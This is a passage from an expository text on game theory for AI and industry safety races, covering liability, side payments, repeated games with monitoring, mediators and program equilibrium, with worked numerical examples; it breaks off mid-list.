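| The firm pays only if it skipped tests (negligence) | Tests | Careful | 6 |

Under negligence, the firm owes no damages if it tests. Testing costs it 3, while not testing exposes it to expected damages of at least 10, so it tests. The customer then knows that any loss will be the customer's own. Taking care costs the customer 1 and saves an expected 4, so due care by both sides is an equilibrium. Strict liability fails here because full compensation leaves the customer no reason to take care. If only the firm's precautions mattered, strict liability would work as well as negligence, and the court would not have to decide how much testing is enough.

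Both rules work only if the firm can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed in 1986 what happens when it can't. If the firm in the example owns only 20, its expected loss from skipping tests is 10% of 20, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would spend on them. It therefore skips the tests, and the total cost returns to 11, as if there were no liability. The firm tests only if its assets exceed 30 under negligence, or 37.5 under strict liability. The threshold is higher under strict liability because a firm that tests must still pay for any accidents, so testing saves it less.

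Fines have the same limit. If the regulator catches one Fast firm in a hundred, the fine has to be above 200 to deter firms. A firm worth 50 can lose only 50, so its expected fine is at most 0.5 and it keeps choosing Fast.

Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can check what the firm does. In the example, full cover under strict liability would cost the firm 16 without tests and 6 with them, so it would spend the 3 on testing. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm tests, the premium is the same either way and the firm has even less reason to test. The other remedy is a rule that applies before any harm occurs, such as a required test. The case for such a rule is stronger when the possible harm is larger relative to the firm's size. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, damages could not take more from a firm than the future profits it already stands to lose.

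### Promises that may cost nothing

People who want a better outcome but can't fine anyone may still be able to promise money. In *K-Implementation* (2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz asked how much such promises cost. The outsider in their model can't change the rules, forbid a choice or collect payments. It can only commit to paying players in certain outcomes, and the players have to believe it. They assume only that players avoid dominated choices.

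In their example, two users each choose a fast or a slow service. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share, each gets half, which is 3 on the fast service or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to separate, so it promises the first user 10 if both choose fast, and the second user 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for the first user and slow for the second, so they separate and the outsider pays nothing.

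The same method works in the stag hunt with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose someone promises 1.1 to any firm that is Safe while its rival is Fast. If its rival is Safe, a firm gets 3 from Safe and 2 from Fast. If its rival is Fast, it gets 1.1 from Safe and 1 from Fast. Safe is therefore dominant, so both firms choose it and the promiser owes nothing.

In any game with finitely many choices, the cost of supporting an outcome is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching while the others stay put. In an equilibrium nobody could gain by switching, so the cost is zero, and Monderer and Tennenholtz show that only equilibria can be supported for free. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm would gain 2 by switching from Safe to Fast, so supporting Safe costs 2 per firm. The outsider must also promise a little over 1 to a firm that stays Safe when its rival chooses Fast, but never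 has to pay it because both firms choose Safe.

The bill of 4 happens to equal the increase in the firms' combined payoff, from 2 to 6. An outsider would pay it only if people other than the firms also benefit, and each firm would end up with 5 for not doing harm.

The theorem on free promises assumes that the players act separately, so it leaves out the risk that they collude to collect the payment. If the two users of the services can make a private deal, they should both choose the fast one. Together they would get 6 from the service and 10 from the outsider, compared with a total of 10 if they choose different services. The promise in the stag hunt is safer, because two firms that staged a Safe–Fast outcome to claim the 1.1 would get 3.1 between them instead of 6.

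### Letting the firms pay each other

Whoever sets a fine or a promised payment has to know the payoffs. Suppose a regulator believes greed is 2 and sets an expected fine of 2.5, but racing against a Safe rival is really worth 6. After the fine, greed is still 0.5 and fear is negative, so one firm races. Mistakes with tolls can do less harm. If the toll on Pigou's narrow road were worth 45 minutes instead of 30, the average journey would take about 49 minutes, still much better than the 60 without a toll. A toll worth an hour would empty the road and bring the average back to 60 minutes.

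The firms may know the payoffs better than the regulator does. In 1994, Hal Varian proposed a mechanism that lets them set the payments. Before they play, each firm offers to pay the other for playing Safe, and something outside the game makes the offers binding. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe the mechanism as a complement to Ronald Coase's argument, in which a farmer pays a rancher to keep cattle off the crops even though the law lets them stray.

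Suppose each firm offers 2. If B is Safe, A gets 3 from Safe, because the two payments cancel, and 5 − 2 = 3 from Fast. If B is Fast, A gets 2 from Safe and 1 from Fast. Safe is never worse, so both firms choose it if they break ties in favor of Safe. Each then gets 3 without outside funding. Neither gains by changing its offer. If A offered 1.9, B would get 2.9 from Safe and 3 from Fast, so B would race and A would drop from 3 to 2. If A offered more than 2, it would pay more for the same choice by B.

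In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma in which each could first offer to pay the other to cooperate. Players who cared only about money should have reached the efficient outcome. Support for the mechanism was encouraging but incomplete, and Andreoni and Varian found signs that a taste for cooperation or for equal shares interfered with the incentives. Payments calculated from monetary payoffs alone may therefore not work as intended when people would have cooperated for nothing or resent an unequal offer.

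### When nobody can tell who did what

So far we have assumed that someone can see which firm was Fast. In a joint project, people may see only the combined result. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that a team in this position can't be efficient if it divides exactly what it produces among its members.

Take two members whose efforts are a and b. They produce a + b, and an effort of a costs its owner a²/2.

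1. One more unit of effort always adds 1 to the output. Efficient effort is where the marginal cost, which is a, equals 1. Both should put in 1, for a surplus of 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1.
2. If they split the output equally, each member keeps only half of what an extra unit of effort adds. Each stops at an effort of 1/2. Output is 1, the two efforts cost 1/8 each, and the surplus is 0.75.
3. No other way of splitting the output solves the problem. To choose an effort of 1, each member would have to receive the whole of the last unit produced. Two members can't both receive the whole of it if what they receive must add up to what there is.

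The team can solve this problem if it is willing to throw output away. Suppose each member gets 1 if the output reaches 2, and otherwise nobody gets anything. With both efforts at 1, each member nets 1/2, and anyone who slacked off would get nothing. But the scheme creates a stag hunt, because if one member does nothing, the other would have to put in 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. The scheme also needs an outsider to take the output when the team falls short, because otherwise the members would agree afterwards to share it. Since the outsider profits when the team falls short, it should not be able to cause a shortfall.

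This explains why it matters who receives the money from a fine. If an industry jointly pays for an untraceable accident and the bill equals the harm, each of n firms bears only one nth of the harm it adds. The state could correct this by charging every firm the full harm, but it would then collect n times the damage. Traceable conduct is much easier to deal with. If the two firms in the running example can see each other's choices, a Fast firm can owe its rival 2.5. Against a Safe rival, a firm then earns 2.5 by choosing Fast and 3 by choosing Safe. Against a Fast rival, it earns 1 by choosing Fast and 2.5 by choosing Safe. Safe is therefore dominant, even though no money leaves the pair.

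### Who spends too little on safety in an AI supply chain

A similar loss appears when one company builds an AI model and others build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice. When it does, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates the fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers.

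The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. With five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm values a cut in its own costs 2.3 times as highly as the industry does. In the same case, though, the firms spend slightly less than would be best for society once consumers' ordinary gains from trade count as well.

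The provider may spend too little on training, because its training helps every customer but the firms bargain over the fee, so it recovers only part of the benefit. It is like the team member who keeps half of the last unit. Suppose the provider captures half of the surplus under a subscription, and its training carries over to the firms' tasks with an exponent of 1/2, so that four times the data gives twice the benefit. As long as the firms also do their own training, the provider then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for more, but each negotiates alone.

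Regulation has different effects depending on where it applies.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | None if they already exceed it, otherwise higher | Lower profits, and firms may give up the model |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Higher only once it exceeds what the firms would have reached anyway | The provider may leave the market |
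| Larger penalties for accidents | Higher | Lower profits |
| Subsidy for safety training | Higher if it goes to whoever does the last of the training | Public money |

The minimum standard for the provider can make the chatbot safer only if it is strict enough that the firms stop training. Below that level, the firms cut their own effort by exactly as much as the provider's extra effort helps them, so the chatbot ends up as safe as before. A moderate standard is still useful because training once upstream is cheaper than repeating it in every firm.

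Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. Adding new liability does raise spending on safety, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost shrinks the market, which lowers the return on safety.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, modelling only errors that are frequent enough for customers to notice and that more data can reduce. For these errors, concern for its reputation gives a firm some of the incentive that regulation would otherwise have to provide. This helps explain why competition makes these firms more careful, although it made the racing firms in the last section less careful. The result gives no reason to expect the same care about a rare disaster in which the firm could lose no more than its own value.

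### Why voters reject a charge that would help them

Even a correctly sized charge needs political support. Suppose the two firms, which now get 1 each, vote on an expected fine of 3 for being Fast. A firm that expects both to stay Fast expects to get 1 − 3 = −2 under the fine. A firm that plans to switch to Safe but expects its rival to stay Fast expects 0. Either firm would vote against the fine, even though it makes Safe dominant and would give them 3 each. A firm that plans to switch should vote for the fine if it thinks the chance that its rival will also switch is above 1/3.

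Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster tested for this mistake in the laboratory in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (2018). Their subjects voted on changes to the game they were playing. Most voted against changes that imposed a direct cost but would have freed them from a social dilemma. They also supported changes that brought a direct benefit but created a dilemma and left them worse off. In both cases they underestimated how much the new rules would change how other people played.

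In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) looked for charges that such voters would accept. Participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. When the reform was a Pigouvian tax, only 27.5% supported it. Support rose to 41.7% when the tax was combined with "priority incentives", which make the reform attractive even to someone who misjudges how others will react. A reform that used only these incentives won 70%, and most of the difference came from the participants with mistaken beliefs.

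A promised payment can work similarly for the two firms. Suppose the fine of 3 comes with a payment of 2 to any firm that is Safe while its rival is Fast. A firm that expects its rival to keep racing then expects 2 under the reform instead of 0. That is more than the 1 it gets today, so it votes yes. Once the fine is in force, both firms choose Safe and neither collects the payment.

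## Use repeated dealings and monitoring

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep safe conduct stable without anyone who has the power to collect fines or the money to make promised payments, because each firm can base its next choice on what the other did last time.

### When future losses outweigh a present gain

Suppose the two firms play the original game every year, and each sees at the end of the year what the other did. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to a payoff one round later. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and there is a one in three chance that the market disappears before then, its δ is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

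Each firm now adopts a strategy that game theorists call Grim: be Safe until someone is Fast, then be Fast forever.

1. If both firms stay Safe, each gets 3 in every round. With later rounds discounted, that is worth 3/(1 − δ).
2. A firm that goes Fast gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Staying Safe is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

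In symbols, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A player who goes Fast gains T − R = 2 once and loses R − P = 2 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, the later rounds together have the same weight as the present one, so the gain equals the loss.

The threat is believable because once a firm expects its rival to be Fast forever, its own best response is to be Fast too. No harsher threat is available, since a firm can always get at least 1 by being Fast. If δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the firms can't keep both Safe every year, but they can take turns being Fast. The firm whose turn it is to be Safe gets 0 this year and 5 next year, which is at least as good as getting 1 in both years if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/4.

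The threshold of 1/2 assumes that every round has the same payoffs. If T rose from 5 to 15 for one year, the gain from going Fast would be 12 instead of 2, and a firm would stay Safe only if its δ were at least 6/7, or about 0.86. An arrangement that has lasted for years can therefore break down when the payoff from going Fast suddenly grows.

### How quickly a rival has to find out

If the rival takes L rounds to find out and respond, a firm that goes Fast gets 5 in each of those rounds. Staying Safe is then at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ, which means δᴸ ≥ 1/2. The minimum δ is 0.5 in the basic case, where L = 1, and rises to about 0.71 for a lag of two rounds and 0.84 for four.

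Suppose an inspector discovers each Fast choice with probability q at the end of its round. Going Fast once gains a player 2 but, with probability q, loses them 2 in every later round, so Safe is at least as good if qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

| δ | Longest fixed lag that keeps both Safe | Lowest chance of detection per round that does so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 round | 67% |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds | 25% |
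| 0.9 | 6 rounds | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds | 5.3% |

With δ = 0.9, random inspection at the lowest sufficient rate takes nine rounds on average to catch a firm that is always Fast. A fixed delay of nine rounds would be too long to deter the firm. Random inspection works better because it might catch the firm as early as the first round, and punishing the firm some rounds earlier adds more to its expected loss than punishing it equally late subtracts. An announced inspection every ninth year is much weaker if the inspector looks only at current conduct, since the firm can be Safe that year and Fast in the other eight. Inspectors should therefore come unannounced or examine past records.

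Disclosure shortens the lag only if the news reaches someone who will respond. If a regulator receives a confidential report and does nothing, L stays the same. It is also not enough for one firm to be open. Suppose δ is 0.8, A publishes its test results every year, and B's conduct takes four years to become known. A has no reason to cheat, but B does, because 0.8⁴ is only 0.41. A would expect this and be Fast from the start. So B may gain by opening its own records, even if it already knows everything about A. The limit on hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's race follows the same logic.

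### The folk theorem

Grim is one of many strategies that can hold players to an outcome. The folk theorem is the result that, with such strategies, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For the two firms, that minimum is 1, because a firm can guarantee itself that much by being Fast.

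Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed how repeated play can sustain payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Players keep to the agreed choices until someone deviates, then return to that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, also allowed harsher punishments, which can hurt the players who impose them. In the two-player case, after a deviation, each player limits the other to the lowest payoff they can force for a fixed number of rounds, and any further deviation restarts the count. Players find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment because that is the quickest way back to the agreed outcome.

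With three or more players, the group minimizes the culprit's payoff for a while, then rewards those who helped punish the culprit. This requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive the same amount. The group can't reward the punishers without also rewarding the culprit, so the theorem fails.

The drawback of the folk theorem is that it allows many equilibria, including bad ones. However patient the firms are, it is still an equilibrium for both to be Fast in every round. Once δ reaches 1/2, the price of stability falls from 3 to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 3. Lopsided arrangements can also be stable. Suppose that A is Fast while B is Safe in three rounds out of five, and both are Safe in the other two. A averages 4.2 and B only 1.2. If B is patient enough, it accepts this, because refusing would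 bring it 1.

Repetition can even support an outcome that is worse for the players than the one-shot equilibrium. Cournot's two sellers earned 16 each by selling 4 units. If they are patient, they could get stuck selling 5 units each and earning 10, because each expects the other to sell far more if it cuts back. Buyers would benefit from that, but repetition also helps sellers collude. When each sells 3 units and earns 18, a cheat would sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. The threshold for Grim is therefore (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53, almost the same as for keeping the two firms Safe. Prompt disclosure of what competitors are doing can help a cartel as much as a safety pact, so it matters which facts the firms disclose.

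### Punishments that both sides would rather drop

Under Grim, once either firm has been Fast, both get 1 a round from then on, although they would each get 3 if they started afresh. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk after a breach may not carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher. If the firms expect to forgive each other, each has little to lose by cheating.

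A different punishment avoids this problem. The firm that cheated must play Safe for one round while its rival plays Fast, and then both return to Safe. The cheater gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 5, so the victim has no reason to end the punishment early. If the cheater refuses, it faces the same demand in the next round. This works for the two firms if δ is at least 2/3. Below that, one round of punishment is not enough to deter cheating.

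It is unclear how much renegotiation matters in practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes a test in which pairs chose how much effort to put into a joint project. When the experimenters added a medium level of effort, the theory predicted that pairs would settle for it because they would renegotiate away the punishments needed to sustain high effort, but subjects rarely chose it. However, they used forgiving strategies more often in games where the theory favoured short punishments.

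### A known last round

Suppose both firms know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any later rounds to consider, so both are Fast. Since nothing they do in the ninth can change the tenth, both are Fast in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which is the last.

The argument is fragile, because it needs each firm to be certain about the other's motives. Fudenberg and Maskin show what happens when a small doubt remains. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will follow Grim even against its own interest, and suppose neither discounts the future. With n rounds left:

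- A firm that goes Fast now can get at most 5, followed by 1 in each of the other n − 1 rounds, or n + 4 in all.
- A firm that follows Grim gets 3n if its rival is committed to Grim. Otherwise the worst it can get is 0 now and 1 in each later round, or n − 1.
- Following Grim is therefore better if 0.1 × 3n + 0.9 × (n − 1) is more than n + 4, which is true when at least 25 rounds remain.

A 100-round game then has an equilibrium in which firms that care only about their own payoffs stay Safe for at least the first 76 rounds. But Fudenberg and Maskin also prove that, in long two-player games, different kinds of doubt can support nearly every outcome that the folk theorem allows, so a small doubt can make safe conduct possible without making it likely.

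People behave differently when they know which round is the last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with fixed-length ones of the same expected length. Subjects cooperated significantly more when the end was random. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in the last round of fixed-length games falls close to zero. But in a similar comparison using contributions to a public good, a random ending did not raise the average contribution.

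An arrangement between firms should therefore have no fixed end date. A firm that has decided to leave the market is in its last round whatever the agreement says, so it needs an incentive to choose Safe that lasts beyond its departure, such as a deposit returned only after its products have proved safe.

### When nobody can be sure who was Fast

So far, each firm could tell whether the other had been Fast or Safe. Suppose instead that the firms see only whether a bad accident happened somewhere in the industry that year. The chance of an accident is 10% if both firms were Safe and 50% if one was Fast. After an accident, both firms are Fast for a fixed number of rounds and then return to Safe.

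With δ = 0.9, the shortest punishment that deters cheating lasts five rounds. Even when both firms are Safe, an accident happens in one round in ten on average, so they spend about a third of their time punishing each other although neither has cheated. Starting from a Safe round, each firm's expected discounted average payoff is 2.46 instead of 3. Under Grim, where an accident would set off punishment forever, it would be only 2.05.

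Better monitoring reduces this waste. If investigators could recognise half of the innocent accidents, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 5%, four rounds of punishment would be enough, and the average would rise to 2.73. Each firm should be willing to pay up to 0.27 a round for such monitoring.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out this logic for a cartel. Its members see the market price but not each other's output, and the price may fall because someone overproduced or because demand was weak. They agree on a trigger price, and each produces its share of a restricted output while the market price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a set time and then resume the restriction.

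No member ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every member can infer that a low price was caused by weak demand. They still go through with the price war because, if they didn't, overproducing would carry no risk and each would start to do it. For the scheme to hold, the extra profit from producing slightly more must exactly balance the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

In Green and Porter's model, sudden price wars help sustain collusion, though economists had taken them as a sign that it was failing. In one of their examples, a price war happens about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which they note is close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Similarly, a lapse into Fast play doesn't by itself show that a safety arrangement has collapsed. The firms' failure to return to Safe afterwards would be stronger evidence.

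Green and Porter's cartel has to punish everyone because a low price does not show who cheated. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that the folk theorem can still hold when observation is noisy. Their main condition is that deviations by different players produce different patterns of public evidence. The group can then shift future payoffs from the likely culprit to the others, so punishment wastes very little if the players are patient. Accident reports that name the product involved are therefore more useful than a count for the whole industry, and they avoid the problem of the team that could see only its combined output.

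### How people play repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. Pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, there was a known chance δ of another. When a game ended, subjects started again with new partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette co-wrote 40% of the papers, but they report that the main results also hold in the others.

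In their seventh game, 49% of subjects began by cooperating if δ was high enough for Grim to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% if it was not. Repetition therefore matters, but about half the subjects still began by defecting when cooperation could be an equilibrium. A stricter threshold for δ explains much of this defection.

The Grim condition assumes that a firm is sure its rival will also play Grim. Suppose instead that the firm must choose between playing Grim and being Fast in every round, and thinks its rival is equally likely to do either.

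1. If the rival is always Fast, playing Grim costs 1, because the firm gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the same as before in later ones.
2. If the rival plays Grim, playing Grim gains 3/(1 − δ) − 5 − δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).
3. With equal chances, Grim is at least as good if this gain is 1 or more, which means δ ≥ 0.6.

In symbols, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), and economists call cooperation risk-dominant when it holds. Unlike the first threshold, it depends on S, the payoff of a firm that was Safe while its rival was Fast. The experiments support including S, because subjects cooperated less when they stood to lose more from cooperating with someone who defected. When δ passed only the first threshold, they cooperated about as rarely as in games with a single round. In the seventh game, 56% began by cooperating if δ passed the stricter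 threshold and 16% if it did not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63% and 20%.

The table shows how confident a firm needs to be that its rival will play Grim before it should play Grim too. The last two columns come from putting the two firms' payoffs into the equations that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to their data.

| δ | Confidence needed | Predicted to start Safe in the first game | Predicted to start Safe in the fifteenth game |
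|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No level is enough | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 58% | 75% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, but they respond more as they gain experience. Subjects whose last partner had started by cooperating were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating with their next partner. A few early defections could therefore make a group less cooperative even when δ is fairly high.

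Even when δ passes the stricter threshold, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Three games with δ at 0.875 all passed. In one, where both the temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone were small, 86% of subjects began by cooperating. In the other two, only about a third did. A designer should therefore aim well above the threshold, and can also lower the threshold by protecting firms that cooperate when others don't. If insurance raised S from 0 to 1, the stricter threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

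The experiments also help explain why people cooperate. Three strategies account for most choices: always defecting, Grim, and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice. Generosity in other games did not predict cooperation when δ was high enough for Grim to work, so most subjects seem to have cooperated for future gains. When the experimenters made observation noisy, subjects became more forgiving. Many waited for a second or third bad signal before punishing, or resumed cooperation after a while. Such forgiveness reduces losses like those in the accident example, where the firms punished each other although neither had cheated.

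These results seem to show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size, because the subjects played in pairs for small sums and knew δ exactly. Firms have to guess each other's δ, and a rival close to bankruptcy may care very little about next year.

### Punishment by fellow players

The eleven-firm game has the same T, R and P as the original, so the threshold for Grim is still 1/2. But a single lapse also harms ten innocent firms, so the group has good reason to look for a punishment that affects only the culprit.

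Economists study such punishments in public-goods experiments. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, so its owner loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32, but keeping all 20 is each player's dominant strategy. After seeing what the others gave, each player may spend some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. People who cared only about money would not do this in the last round or, by the unravelling argument, in any earlier one.

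Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when it costs them money and brings them no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Contributions were much higher when punishment was possible. Because people will punish at a loss, the threat is believable even in the last round, when Grim cannot deter free riding. However, each act of punishment lowers the earnings of both people involved.

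Punishers may also pick the wrong target. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public-goods experiment with groups of students around the world. In some places, participants often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Revenge is one likely motive, since someone punished for giving too little may suspect the most generous members and retaliate against them. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, and where it was common, the option to punish did much less to raise contributions.

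An industry that lets its members sanction one another runs the same risk. Firms could sanction a careful rival whose published test results make them look bad. It would be safer to allow a sanction only after someone outside the dispute has confirmed that the accused firm skipped its tests.

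## Use binding agreements, mediators and conditional commitments

Repeated dealings can't help firms that face each other only once. The devices below can work in a single round because each adds something to the game that a firm's choice or payoff can depend on.

| Device | What it adds | Games it can mend | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated signal | Advice to each player before the choice | Chicken and stag hunt, but not a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | A source that nobody rigs |
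| Conditional commitment | A choice that depends on who has signed | All three | Someone who holds the signers to it |
| Mediator | Someone who chooses for those who delegate | All three | A mediator who keeps to the announced plan |
| Program | A choice that depends on the other player's program | All three | Each player really running the program it showed |
| Side payments | Money that changes hands depending on the choices | Some games, but not reliably a prisoner's dilemma | Courts that enforce the offers |

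### Signals that both sides want to follow

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described games in which each player receives a recommendation from an outside source before choosing. The players are in a correlated equilibrium if each does best by following their recommendation when the others follow theirs.

A traffic light works this way. Two drivers reach a crossing together. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each gets −10 if they crash. Without a light, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to go with probability 1/11. Each then expects 0, since going brings 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0. Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. The driver with the red light knows that the other has green, so going would mean a crash, and the driver with the green light knows that the other will stop.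 Both obey without police, and each expects 1/2.

Signals can do the same for two firms playing chicken, with T = 5, R = 3, P = −2 and S = 0. In the mixed equilibrium each firm expects 1.5. If a coin flip decides which firm goes Fast, each expects 2.5. Each expects even more with a device of Aumann's, which *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* describes for a similar game. Someone draws one of three equally likely cards, marked Safe–Safe, Safe–Fast and Fast–Safe, and tells each firm only its own part.

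- A firm told to be Fast knows that the other was told to be Safe. It gets 5 by obeying and 3 by disobeying.
- A firm told to be Safe thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Safe brings (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and Fast brings (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, so it has no reason to disobey.

Each firm's expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 5)/3, or about 2.67. The card must stay secret, because a firm that knew it was Safe–Safe would go Fast.

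No such device can help in the original prisoner's dilemma. Signals can only change what a firm expects the others to do, and a firm told to be Safe does better by going Fast whatever it expects.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

A firm that binds itself to be Safe whatever happens gets 0, because its rival chooses Fast, so it needs a conditional commitment. But if each firm promises to be Safe if and only if the other is, the promises don't determine which they choose, because both firms keep their word whether both are Safe or both are Fast.

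Suppose each firm can sign a pledge to be Safe if the other has signed too, and to be Fast otherwise. This avoids circularity because each pledge depends only on whether the other firm has signed, which a court can check before anyone acts.

| | B is Safe | B is Fast | B signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is Safe | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A is Fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A signs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

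A firm that signs gets the same payoff as it would by going Fast, unless the other firm also signs, in which case it gets 3 instead of 1. So a firm never does worse by signing than by going Fast. Both firms signing is an equilibrium. Neither signing and both going Fast is still an equilibrium too, but a firm that sees any chance of the other signing has reason to sign.

A mediator can produce the same table without a pledge. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to play on the players' behalf but can't stop anyone from playing for themselves. Here, the mediator announces that it will play Safe for both firms if both delegate to it, and Fast for a firm that delegates alone. In the table, "A signs" becomes "A delegates". *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares using a mediator to drivers letting a navigation system choose their route.

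Because the mediator makes both choices, it can carry out plans that a signal can't. When T is 7, the total is highest when one firm is Fast and the other Safe. A firm that was only advised to be Safe would ignore the advice. A mediator can toss a coin and play Fast for one firm and Safe for the other, so that each has an expected payoff of 3.5. A firm that refused to delegate would face a Fast rival and get at most 1. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) reports Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that in every symmetric game some mediator can reach the highest total with everyone willing to delegate.

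With more players, the mediator has to be willing to punish firms that stay out. In the eleven-firm game, a Safe firm gets 0.3 for each other Safe firm, and a Fast firm gets 1 plus 0.4 for each Safe firm. The mediator could play Safe for everyone if all eleven delegate, and Fast for all who delegated if anyone stays out. If the others delegate, a firm gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. Several firms couldn't all gain by leaving together either, because any that played Safe would get at most 3, and if they all played Fast, they would get 1 each.

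A mediator that always did what was best for the firms that delegated to it would fail. If one firm stayed out, the other ten would get 2.7 each from being Safe and only 1 each from being Fast, so the mediator would keep them Safe. The firm outside would get 5, and every firm would want to be that one. Ivanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a mediator alongside artificial agents. When the mediator learned only to maximize welfare, agents sometimes refused to delegate so that they could exploit those who had.

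### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, dispensed with the mediator. Each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before it chooses. The simplest program that makes both firms Safe is:

> If the other program is identical to this one, be Safe. Otherwise, be Fast.

If both firms submit it, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts don't match, so B's program plays Fast. A then gets 1 if its own program plays Fast and 0 if it plays Safe, so A loses at least 2 by deviating.

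The program only has to compare two files, not predict what its rival will do. In effect, each firm punishes a deviation in the same round in which it happens. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem for games played once. In a program equilibrium, players can reach any payoffs that independent choices, randomized or not, could produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum it can guarantee itself. The result doesn't depend on how patient the players are. As in repeated games, the bad equilibrium remains, because two programs that always play Fast are best responses to each other.

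*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts company bylaws and constitutions as "programs", as long as each side can inspect the other's. A firm must not be able to show one set of rules and follow another. Cournot's two sellers could use the same method to hold each other to 3 units.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it requires an exact match. If one firm's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, two equivalent programs will play Fast against each other. Two later designs check what the other program does instead of comparing its text.

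*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops one of these programs, which searches for a proof that the other program will be Safe against it. If it finds one it is Safe, and otherwise it is Fast. Two such programs will be Safe with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the theorem guarantees that you can prove the statement itself.

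1. Take the statement that this program is Safe against a copy of itself.
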